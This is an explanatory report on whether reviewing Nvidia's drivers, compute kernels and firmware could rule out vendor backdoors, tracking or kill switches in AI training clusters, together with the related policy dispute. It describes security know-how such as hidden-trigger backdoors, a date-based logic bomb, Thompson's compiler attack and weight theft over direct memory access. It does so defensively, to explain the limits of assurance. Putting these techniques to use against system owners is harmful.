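# Whether inspecting GPU drivers and kernels can rule out vendor access to AI training clusters

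## What lies between a training job and the chip vendor

A training cluster is a group of servers, from a handful to many thousands, that work together to train an AI model. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, do nearly all the arithmetic. The American company Nvidia makes most of the GPUs in these clusters and writes much of the software that runs them. It publishes part of that software as source code, the text that programmers write, and ships the rest only as machine code. Buyers, regulators and governments have begun to ask whether a chip maker in this position could keep some control over a cluster after the sale, and whether inspecting the software would be enough to tell.

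Vendor-controlled access means any ability of the chip maker to read, report on, alter or disable a cluster without the owner's consent at the time. It includes features that aren't malicious, such as a remote-support feature with a careless default setting. The narrower term "backdoor" means a deliberately built, undisclosed way past a system's normal access controls. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip, by remote command or on a preset condition. A kill switch that the vendor documents is not a backdoor.

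Proposals to inspect "drivers and kernels" are ambiguous because engineers use "kernel" for two unrelated things. The kernel of an operating system such as Linux is the central program that controls memory, devices and everything else on the machine. A compute kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Nvidia's kernel-mode driver, which runs inside the operating system's kernel with full privileges, has public source code, but many of Nvidia's compute kernels do not. Someone who promises to "review the kernel code" could mean either kind, and the two jobs differ enormously in difficulty.

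### One multiplication, layer by layer

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the work in training a language model. A single multiplication passes through these layers on its way to the chip:

| Layer | Job | What the owner can read |
|---|---|---|
| Training framework | Turns the model into a series of operations | Open source |
| Vendor libraries and compute kernels | Choose and supply the GPU program for each operation | Mostly closed, readable as machine code; some parts open source |
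| User-mode driver | Loads compute kernels and writes hardware commands | Closed, readable as machine code |
| Kernel-mode driver | Sets up memory and access to the GPU | Open source |
| GSP firmware | Starts and manages the chip | Closed; the owner has the file (readable as machine code unless encrypted) but cannot watch it run |
| Boot code fixed in the chip | Checks and starts the first firmware | Not readable by the owner |
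| Silicon | Does the arithmetic | Not readable by the owner |

A researcher writes the multiplication as one line in PyTorch, a widely used open-source training framework. PyTorch normally passes the request to one of two Nvidia libraries of matrix routines, cuBLAS or cuBLASLt, and has a setting for choosing between them. The library then selects which compute kernel to run. In *Performance Issue*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, someone with an Nvidia A100 found that kernels written for an older generation of GPU made up about 65% of a performance profile. A reply explained that cuBLAS selects kernels using its own heuristics, which PyTorch doesn't control. The user later found that the choice depended on whether the input matrix was stored in one unbroken block of memory. The same line of Python can therefore launch different machine code from one run to the next. A reviewer has to cover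 the whole library, because the kernel used in a test may not be the one that runs in production.

Some of this layer is public. Nvidia's list of open-source projects includes CUTLASS, a set of templates for building fast compute kernels, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. cuBLAS is closed and ships as binary files, but these can still be read. Nvidia's *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026) describes tools that extract compute kernels from compiled programs and libraries and print them as assembly, the human-readable form of machine code. In the manual's example, a kernel that adds two lists of numbers comes out as seventeen instructions. Two fetch the inputs, one adds them, one stores the sum, and most of the rest work out which numbers this copy of the program should handle. A production matrix-multiplication kernel is far longer, and its assembly doesn't include the programmer's comments.

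Nvidia's *End User License Agreement* (2025) also restricts inspection. It covers both the display driver and the toolkit for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and forbids users to "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble" any portion of either. Nvidia distributes a disassembler, but the licence bars people from using it on Nvidia's own libraries. Enforcement of the ban by courts would vary by country, but a company that wants to inspect cuBLAS would be wise to get written permission first.

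cuBLAS next calls the user-mode driver, the part of the GPU driver that runs within an application and turns its requests into hardware commands. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, set out the sequence. The driver writes the commands into a buffer in memory. It adds an entry to a circular queue, giving the buffer's address and length. Then it writes to the "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals waiting work, and the GPU fetches the commands and passes them to the units that compute or copy data. For speed, the user-mode driver rings the doorbell directly, without going through the operating system. The kernel-mode driver has to map the doorbell into the application's memory beforehand, but individual commands then bypass it.

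An inspector can learn only a limited amount from Nvidia's published source, because each multiplication passes through the closed user-mode driver and not the driver layer with public code. The user-mode driver also loads the compute kernels at run time. If a program carries its kernels in PTX, an intermediate language, the driver compiles them into machine code at that point. An inspector who has read a kernel on disk still has to show that the GPU receives the same instructions.

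The kernel-mode driver is the layer best suited to source inspection. Nvidia first released its source in May 2022. The published version worked with the same firmware and user-mode software as the closed one, so the layers above and below it stayed closed. According to Nvidia's driver manual, every release now comes with matching source, and GPUs of the Blackwell generation and later work only with the open version. The installer supplies this driver already compiled, so an owner who uses it that way lacks binary equivalence, which is proof that the installed program came from the source code the inspectors read. The manual also explains how to build the driver from source, which largely solves the problem at this layer.

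Owners may soon be able to replace Nvidia's kernel driver. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes nvdriver, an experimental open-source substitute that outside developers built using AI-assisted reverse engineering. It runs existing CUDA programs unchanged but still relies on Nvidia's closed user-mode components.

Nvidia's kernel-mode driver leaves some work to firmware, which is software that runs on small processors inside the GPU or server, outside the operating system's view. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) reports that the GPU's firmware handles a good portion of what AMD's and Intel's drivers do in the Linux kernel. This firmware runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which, according to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, takes over start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the main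 processor. The firmware files come with each driver release and are stored on the owner's disk. *GSP Firmware* also gives a setting that turns the firmware off, but this doesn't help on current hardware, because Nvidia states that the open driver depends on the GSP, and Blackwell chips accept only the open driver. The GPU also contains other small processors, which check firmware and handle encryption.

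All of this is signed firmware, meaning that the chip runs it only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature from the vendor. Nvidia computes the signature with a secret key, and the chip checks it with a matching public key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the kernel-mode driver hands the GSP's firmware to a separate security processor, which verifies the first piece before letting it run. That piece then verifies the next. This chain of checks starts from a root of trust, the hardware and first code that all later checks depend on. Signing stops anyone without the key, including attackers and the chip's owner, from substituting their own firmware, but it does not restrict Nvidia. A valid signature shows who issued the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the code does.

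The silicon lies below the firmware. A hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits, would leave no trace in any source code or binary. Looking for one requires opening the chip's package, and Gu and colleagues note that such physical work on modern GPUs has a high chance of permanently damaging the chip. An owner can inspect a sample of chips this way, but not the ones that will be used for training.

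### Other processors with a way in

Like the GPU, a server's baseboard management controller runs closed firmware. This small computer on the main board, usually with its own network port, lets administrators monitor, restart and update the server remotely, even when the main processor is off. Gu and colleagues count it among the interfaces through which an attacker could interact with a GPU's configuration. Its firmware usually comes from the server maker or a specialist supplier, so a buyer who vets only Nvidia would overlook it.

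Network cards have a more direct route. Many devices can read and write memory without involving the main processor, which is known as direct memory access. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to the GPU's own memory, and clusters use it so that GPUs in different servers can exchange results quickly. Gu and colleagues observe that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. A network card with this access can therefore read a model's unencrypted weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without the host's operating system handling the transfer. Switches carry the traffic between servers. Nvidia sells both the cards and the switches, and both run firmware.

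### Five forms of access, and which need a network

"Access" covers several abilities, and they differ most in whether they need a connection to the outside.

Reading data out requires a path, usually a network. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about five years at 100 kilobits per second, a rate that is easier to hide. An encryption key or a short extract of training data would take only moments at either rate. Without a network, someone has to carry the data out, for instance on a component returned to the manufacturer for repair.

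Reporting location or use also needs a connection, but only to send a few bytes occasionally, and such a message could resemble ordinary maintenance traffic. Some legitimate functions already contact Nvidia. In attestation, for example, a chip issues a signed report of the firmware and settings it is running, and the software that carries out the process checks certificates with an Nvidia service.

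Disabling a cluster by remote command requires a network connection. A preset condition does not, and it could be a date, a count of operating hours or the absence of a renewal code. The vendor can also act through its software licence, though this is slower. Nvidia's licence lets the company terminate the agreement if it decides to stop providing the software in a country. The user must then stop using the software, but termination does not itself switch anything off.

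A vendor could silently alter training results without a connection to the cluster. A compute kernel, firmware or the chip's circuits could return slightly wrong numbers under a rare condition, which the training data could trigger. Training involves so much rounding and randomness that the owner of a model that turns out slightly worse than expected would have little reason to suspect the hardware.

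To replace firmware through an update, the vendor needs a way to deliver it, but a disk carried into the building is enough. The owner may well agree to the update without knowing everything it contains. An update can also introduce any of the other forms of access. Inspection findings apply only to the version inspected, and GSP firmware changes with the driver, so every inspection eventually goes out of date. An owner can refuse updates but will then miss security fixes.

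An air gap is the most direct defense against forms of vendor access that depend on a network. It separates a cluster from every outside network, so data enters or leaves only by controlled physical transfer. The servers remain connected to one another, and training runs as before. Whatever the firmware contains, there is then no ordinary way to send in a remote shutdown command or send out stolen weights. Air gaps can leak and have other drawbacks, and they do not protect against a preset shutdown date or a corrupted calculation.

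### What "rule out" can mean, and who is asking

People who want vendor access "ruled out" may be asking for any of three results.

Proof of absence would show that nothing in the system gives the vendor access. It has to cover every layer in the table, as well as the management controller and the network equipment, because any component left unread could provide that access. Even a careful reading of the open-source driver falls far short of that proof.

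A more modest aim is to make discovery likely, so that a vendor who planted a backdoor would run a serious risk of exposure. If one review has a probability *p* of finding a particular backdoor, then *n* independent reviews all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.3, five reviews all miss it about 17% of the time. This formula assumes that the reviews are independent, but five teams that read the same public source with the same tools will tend to miss the same things. For a backdoor in a layer that none of them can read, *p* is zero.

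Without ruling out a backdoor, the owner can try to make it useless by removing what it needs to work. An air gap blocks remote commands, and repeating a sample of calculations on another vendor's chips can catch some altered results. Neither measure requires reading the vendor's code, but each addresses only some forms of access.

Which result is worth paying for depends on who wants it. A private buyer can see what Nvidia ships and publishes, plus anything more it can negotiate with a large order. Nvidia's standard licence caps its total liability at ten US dollars, so a buyer could recover little under it if something went wrong. But Nvidia sells to thousands of customers and has a great deal to lose if hidden access is exposed, so many buyers may find a good chance of discovery a sufficient deterrent.

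A regulator can go further by demanding documents and making sales conditional on the answers. In the vendor's home country, it can also compel the company to comply. Elsewhere, its main leverage is its control over market access.

A foreign state that distrusts the vendor's government is in the hardest position. It can summon the company's local representatives, as China's internet regulator did in 2025 over Nvidia's H20 chip, and it may have laboratories that can take chips apart. But it cannot compel the head office to open its signing systems or design files. It also has reason to fear an order from the vendor's government, which might care very little about Nvidia's future sales. The risk of discovery is a weak deterrent to anyone who intends to use a kill switch once, in a crisis, because discovery would matter little to them by then. The state therefore needs proof that no kill switch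 exists, or a cluster on which one would not work.

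## What Nvidia and governments have said and required

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that officials demanded that the company explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit relevant materials. The US government had lifted a block on H20 sales about two weeks earlier, so a security complaint could also slow the newly permitted purchases.

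The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that Nvidia has mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also pointed to a call by US lawmakers for tracking features on advanced chips sold overseas. Neither point is direct evidence about the H20. Nvidia might know how to build a remote shutdown without having put one in this chip, and lawmakers who want to require tracking presumably think the chips don't already do it. Tang's account of the regulator's statement mentions no direct evidence, such as a shutdown routine in the firmware, a recorded message that no documented feature explains, or a chip that stopped working on command.

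Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". In a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also denied that its chips contain kill switches or spyware. It said it opposes built-in controls because they are single points of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to take over. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for government access. Researchers found flaws that could have let outsiders tamper with the system, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it.

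The Clipper story is a good reason for a sensible company not to build a backdoor, but it is not evidence about what is in the H20. Nvidia mentions "independent validation" as part of good security practice in its statement, but names no laboratory that examined the chip and no report that a customer could read. Neither side published anything that an outsider could use to check its claim about the hardware.

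The denial is also narrow, and could be true even if Nvidia had some access to a buyer's cluster. Nvidia describes kill switches as controls that can "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". That description excludes a shutdown on a preset date, which isn't remote, and a licence check that the customer agreed to by contract. It also excludes Nvidia's ability to sign new firmware, provided the owner agrees to install it.

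Within those limits, a buyer has some reason to trust the denial, because Nvidia knows its own designs better than anyone and a lie would expose it to lawsuits and the loss of foreign customers. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been confidently wrong about a related matter. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that he told reporters in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he did believe systems containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Smuggling happens after a sale, often through shell companies, so Huang had less direct knowledge of it than of his company's designs. His reversal is a reason not to accept an executive's assurance in place of measurement,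 especially when the company profits from the answer, though it doesn't suggest that the denial of backdoors is false. Even a sincere executive may not know what one engineer or supplier has done.

### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor their GPUs across data centers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the data could indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

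A year later, on November 30, 2026, Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. In his written testimony to the Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that Nvidia developed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

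Nvidia's announcement explains the purpose of the location check but not its method. The method that advocates of such checks discuss most is network delay, which Transformer describes with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It takes four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip.
2. The chip answers with proof of its identity, which it produces with a secret key built into the hardware. This is a use of attestation.
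3. The server measures the time *t* between sending the message and receiving the answer.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than *d* = *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light.

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 kilometers of distance. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server is in the same city. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometers away at its nearest point, so a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. If the chip's reply reaches the server within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometers and can't be in mainland China.

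A fast reply can show that a chip is within a certain distance of the landmark. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has been moved, because congested networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to compute its answer all add delay. Faking a fast reply is much harder than delaying one. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a computer near the landmark. The test gives only a maximum distance, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to find a building.

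From a location check of this kind, the landmark's operator learns that a particular chip was on at a particular time and answered from a particular network address. The check doesn't need access to the training data or the model, or a command that stops the chip. Responding to Nvidia's statement, Transformer says that delay-based checks require neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that they would not expose the data the chips process.

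The description covers only the general method, so a buyer still has to find out what Nvidia's tool does, and especially which layer its reporting code runs in. An owner can disassemble an ordinary program on the server, log its network traffic and delete it, but can't watch code run in GSP firmware. It also matters who receives the messages and whether anyone but Nvidia can decrypt them, because an owner who sees only encrypted traffic can measure how much data leaves the building but can't read it. Published source code would answer some of these questions if the owner could also confirm that Nvidia's binary was built from it.

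Nvidia's November announcement also raises the issue of consent. The company will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold, and the company says the number is growing. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the products are still there.

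In its statement against kill switches, Nvidia defended phone-tracking features as "optional software features, controlled by the user". A neocloud in Malaysia that must run Fleet Intelligence as a condition of buying chips knows about the tool but now has little choice about using it. An AI developer that rents the neocloud's GPUs may have no say. The arrangement becomes vendor-controlled access if the neocloud can't turn off the reports when it wants to, though it isn't a backdoor. The tool also needs a connection, which is hard to reconcile with an air gap.

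### The Chip Security Act

While Nvidia was developing its own tool, members of Congress were trying to require some form of tracking. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a matching bill. China's regulator mentioned this proposal when it summoned Nvidia.

The Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines this as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the examples include periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate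 for that version, lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. A legal attestation here is a company's signed declaration, not the signed report that a chip produces.

The Commerce Department would choose among these. It could satisfy the committee's version by sending auditors to count serial numbers, without changing the chips. Supporters tend to describe the bill more narrowly. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed it, says it would require manufacturers to implement "technical security measures". What code the law would add to a cluster won't be known until the department issues its regulations.

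The committee also gave industry and the department more time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the two versions. Rehman has no legal training and objects to the delays, but quotes the clauses at length:

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
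| Final rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assessment of "enhanced" mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Enhanced mechanisms become compulsory | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them, within two years of finishing the assessment |

The one-year requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, which probably means audits, paperwork and software for existing chips rather than new circuits. The enhanced mechanisms are more open-ended, because the clause that lets the department impose them doesn't specify what they may do to a chip. They might not take effect until four years after enactment, so a foreign buyer planning to run a cluster for five years has to allow for controls that nobody has yet defined.

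As a standalone bill, the Act has not advanced beyond the committee, which approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its sponsors' best chance is now the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for a group of chip measures that members of his committee wanted to add to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on, which combines the version the committee reported in June with the one the House passed in July.

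The negotiated bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. These were still a proposal when the text came out on December 8, because the House had not yet voted on the bill, though a vote could come that week. The definition and deadlines above come from the March committee version, and the negotiated text may differ.

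A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the same bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If it passes in that form, the owners whose legally bought Blackwell chips are tracked will be outside China, in places such as Malaysia, through which smugglers are known to route their purchases.

### The dispute over whether tracking is needed and feasible

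Supporters of the Act point to the scale of chip smuggling. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them, ship them on and then dissolve the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security has too few people to trace these shipments, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act's extra work to require only ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The sponsors also offer exporters a benefit in the original bill, which suggests that the government can relax some controls and let more countries receive larger shipments if it can confirm where chips are.

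The supporters also say location checks would be cheap. Grunewald's colleagues estimated that rolling out the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They also estimated that the checks would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using servers they rented from Google's cloud.

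In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups sent the House Foreign Affairs Committee a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that a major change to a chip's architecture takes two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that the necessary key is already in Nvidia's processors. Grunewald's institute estimates that the remaining work could take as little as six months. The committee's one-year deadline would leave enough time for a software or firmware update by that estimate, but not for a redesigned chip.

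Foster said in a November 2026 interview that Nvidia's engineers privately agree with him, and that the company's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in the story. But the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence fit his account better than the association's phrase "potentially infeasible". The association may have meant something more demanding, such as a check that a determined smuggler can't defeat on any chip in any country, which nobody has shown to be possible.

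The commercial objection is stronger than the technical one. Foreign customers who distrust tracked chips can buy from someone else. Transformer reported that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips within a year. Mandatory tracking would give Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a selling point, although their chips were still far behind. The objection also supports Nvidia's case that it has no hidden access, because if customers would leave over a declared location check, a secret kill switch would be a far greater risk to the company.

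### From declared tracking to hidden control

China's regulator treated the technology for tracking chips and for shutting them down as one problem. Nvidia said it had no backdoors, then introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for locating chips. The tool is weak evidence that the regulator's suspicion was right, because Congress was pressing Nvidia to stop smuggling, which gave the company an obvious reason to offer the tool even if it had no backdoors.

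Evidence supports a suspicion to the extent that it would be more likely if the suspicion were true than if it were false. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% estimate that Nvidia's chips contain a hidden kill switch, and that Nvidia would be 1.2 times as likely to release a location tool if the switch existed as if it didn't. Learning about Fleet Intelligence should then raise the estimate to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but a much higher ratio would be hard to justify because the smuggling problem explains the tool so well. The ratio might even be below one, since a company with a secret tracker would have some reason not to draw attention to the subject.

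The continued smuggling is weak evidence that US agencies don't routinely track Nvidia chips in secret. If they could already locate every chip, they would have less need for audits, a new law or a tool that customers must agree to run. But the smuggling isn't evidence against a kill switch, because a government saving one for a war would not reveal it to catch smugglers.

If Petrie is right, chips already in data centers hold the key that the proposed location checks need, and an update could let the checks use it. Nvidia could then add a new reporting function to a chip years after selling it, as long as the owner installs the update. Routine reports to Nvidia would also make any secret message harder to detect among the traffic.

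Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences could disable a cluster by refusing to renew them. This kill switch would be publicly declared, so a buyer wouldn't need to inspect any code to learn that it existed.

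Laws and public statements are therefore most useful to a buyer for finding declared access. They show that non-US neoclouds will have to run Fleet Intelligence, that Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking, and that one sponsor of that requirement wants to go further. They also reveal incentives, such as Nvidia's fear of losing foreign customers, but they can't rule out undeclared access. Even a law that banned hidden controls would only penalize building them, and the government that passed it could exempt its own intelligence agencies.

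## What theory says about proving that code has no backdoor

Public statements and laws can't settle what is in the code. Computer scientists know fairly exactly what inspectors could prove, and what they would still have to take on trust, if Nvidia gave them the source code of every driver, library and firmware file and unlimited time to study it.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a given way. The theorem covers any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting a secret password. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as containing the word "password", which a simple search can check.

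The reasoning rests on an older result by Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a perfect backdoor detector existed. For any program P, one could write a program Q that runs P in a sealed simulation and opens a backdoor if P stops. Q has a working backdoor exactly when P stops, so running the detector on Q would show whether P stops. No procedure can do that for every P, so a perfect detector can't exist.

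Rice's theorem allows for a proof that one particular program has no backdoor, and for a tool that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a tool can approve only the programs it proves clean and reject the rest, including some that have no backdoor. A large buyer or a regulator could require the vendor to write its code in a form the tool can handle, so the theorem is not a good reason for a vendor to refuse to try.

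Strictly, the theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real chip has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle work through them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, too many to check in practice.

A more practical difficulty is that "no backdoor" does not yet have a precise definition. Code that lets the holder of a secret key replace the firmware could be a backdoor or an ordinary update mechanism, depending on whether the vendor disclosed it. Engineers avoid this problem by writing a specification, a complete description of what the program may do, and proving that the program does that and nothing else.

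### What a formal proof covers

The best-known example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that mainly keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate. According to seL4's developers, their machine-checked proof shows that the C source code behaves as specified "and nothing more". A backdoor command that the specification doesn't mention would be extra behavior, so the proof would fail. For some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the machine code, so the owner doesn't have to trust the compiler that translates one into the other.

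The developers finished the main proof in 2009 and report no functional defects since then in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. In that time they have found small defects in every class of kernel code that the proof doesn't cover.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those omissions. The proof takes about 340 lines of assembly code (in the Arm version) and 1,200 lines of boot code on trust. It assumes that the hardware works as described and that nobody has tampered with it. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

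The proof assumes that no device other than the main processor has direct memory access, or that any such device behaves correctly. This is especially problematic for a training cluster, because GPUs and network cards both have direct memory access. A proof about the host's kernel would therefore hold only if the devices under suspicion did not misuse that access.

The same problem limits how well an owner can confine the vendor's code instead of reading it. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that an owner can run a large, unverified program next to critical ones, and the kernel will stop it from interfering with them. Confinement gives less protection against Nvidia's closed user-mode driver, because the driver sends commands to a GPU that can access memory by itself.

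Nvidia also uses formal proof in some of the firmware that an inspector would most like to see. *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the tools, describes how Nvidia adopted SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs about code. In late 2018 a small team took three months to convert nearly all of two programs from C to SPARK, one of them a root of trust for several security processors. By mid-2022 more than fifty Nvidia developers had learned SPARK, and the company was using it for the code that authenticates the GPU's firmware and for parts of the boot code. Daniel Rohrer, Nvidia's vice president of software security, said the company preferred proof because "testing security is pretty much impossible".

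Nvidia uses SPARK mainly to prove that code has no run-time errors, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. For some components, it also proves that the code matches its specification. Only this stronger proof can exclude a backdoor, because a login routine that accepts a second, secret password can run without ever causing a run-time error. James Xu, who manages GPU software security at Nvidia, says he can tell outside auditors that they don't need to check the code line by line for misused pointers and overflows. He is right about those errors, but auditors would still have to read the code to find a secret password.

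The stronger proof also depends on who wrote the specification. If Nvidia's specification says that the chip must obey an undocumented command, then code that obeys it counts as correct. A customer therefore learns very little from the verdict "proved" without reading the specification.

According to AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), which is based on a talk by two Nvidia engineers, Nvidia ships 10 to 40 small control processors in each chipset and uses SPARK only in selected modules of their firmware, so these proofs don't cover the rest. Where SPARK code calls a C routine, the tools can prove that the call is made correctly, but engineers still have to test what the routine does.

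The hardware underneath can fail too. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) describes an exercise in which security researchers attacked Nvidia firmware written in SPARK. They found a weakness in RISC-V, the published instruction set that the processor follows, and exploited it by glitching the chip, which means disturbing its operation so that it makes a mistake. Moy, who works at AdaCore, takes this as a compliment to SPARK, since the attackers had to look elsewhere. The attack is also a case where a proof was sound but one of its assumptions failed.

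### Why testing misses a secret trigger

Without a proof, an owner can run the system and watch for misbehavior. This works badly against hidden code that waits for a trigger, a condition chosen by whoever planted it. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a doctoral dissertation on hidden code in compilers, concludes that ordinary testing is extremely unlikely to find code that responds only to very specific inputs.

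Suppose a GPU misbehaves when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester who tries a billion a second needs

2^64 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

to try them all. A full year of flawless results would cover about 0.17% of the possibilities.

A million testers working in parallel could finish in about five hours. But whoever plants the trigger can lengthen it to 128 bits, only sixteen bytes, and the same testers would then need about 10^16 years. They would need even longer if they didn't know where to enter the number. The trigger could just as easily be a pattern in the training data or an odd sequence of ordinary commands.

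Some triggers are much easier to find. Wheeler recounts how Roger Duronio, a system administrator at the financial firm UBS PaineWebber, left behind a few lines of C that compared the current time with a date in March 2002. On that date, more than 1,000 of the company's computers began deleting files. Earlier tests with the clock set correctly would have found nothing, but a tester who sets the clock forward one day at a time can cover ten years in about 3,650 runs. This method fails if the hidden code counts its own hours of operation instead of reading the system clock. Experiments are needed to measure how often testers catch triggers of medium difficulty.

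Reading code has a large advantage over testing it when looking for a backdoor. Random tests would take centuries to trigger a backdoor that waits for a specific 64-bit value, but a reviewer might notice the unexplained comparison in a minute. This only works if the reviewer is reading the same code that the machine runs.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how source code can be clean while the program made from it is not. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes an attack on the C compiler, which was itself written in C. It works as follows:

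1. Thompson adds some lines to the compiler's source. When the compiler translates Unix's login program, they insert a password that only he knows.
2. He adds more lines that act when the compiler translates its own source. They insert both sets of lines into the new compiler. This is possible because a program can contain, and reproduce, a full copy of its own text.
3. He compiles the altered source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official one.
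4. He deletes all his lines from the source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who rebuilds the compiler from that source has to use the installed version, which puts both changes back. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have attacked a lower layer, such as a processor's microcode, where the change would be even harder to detect.

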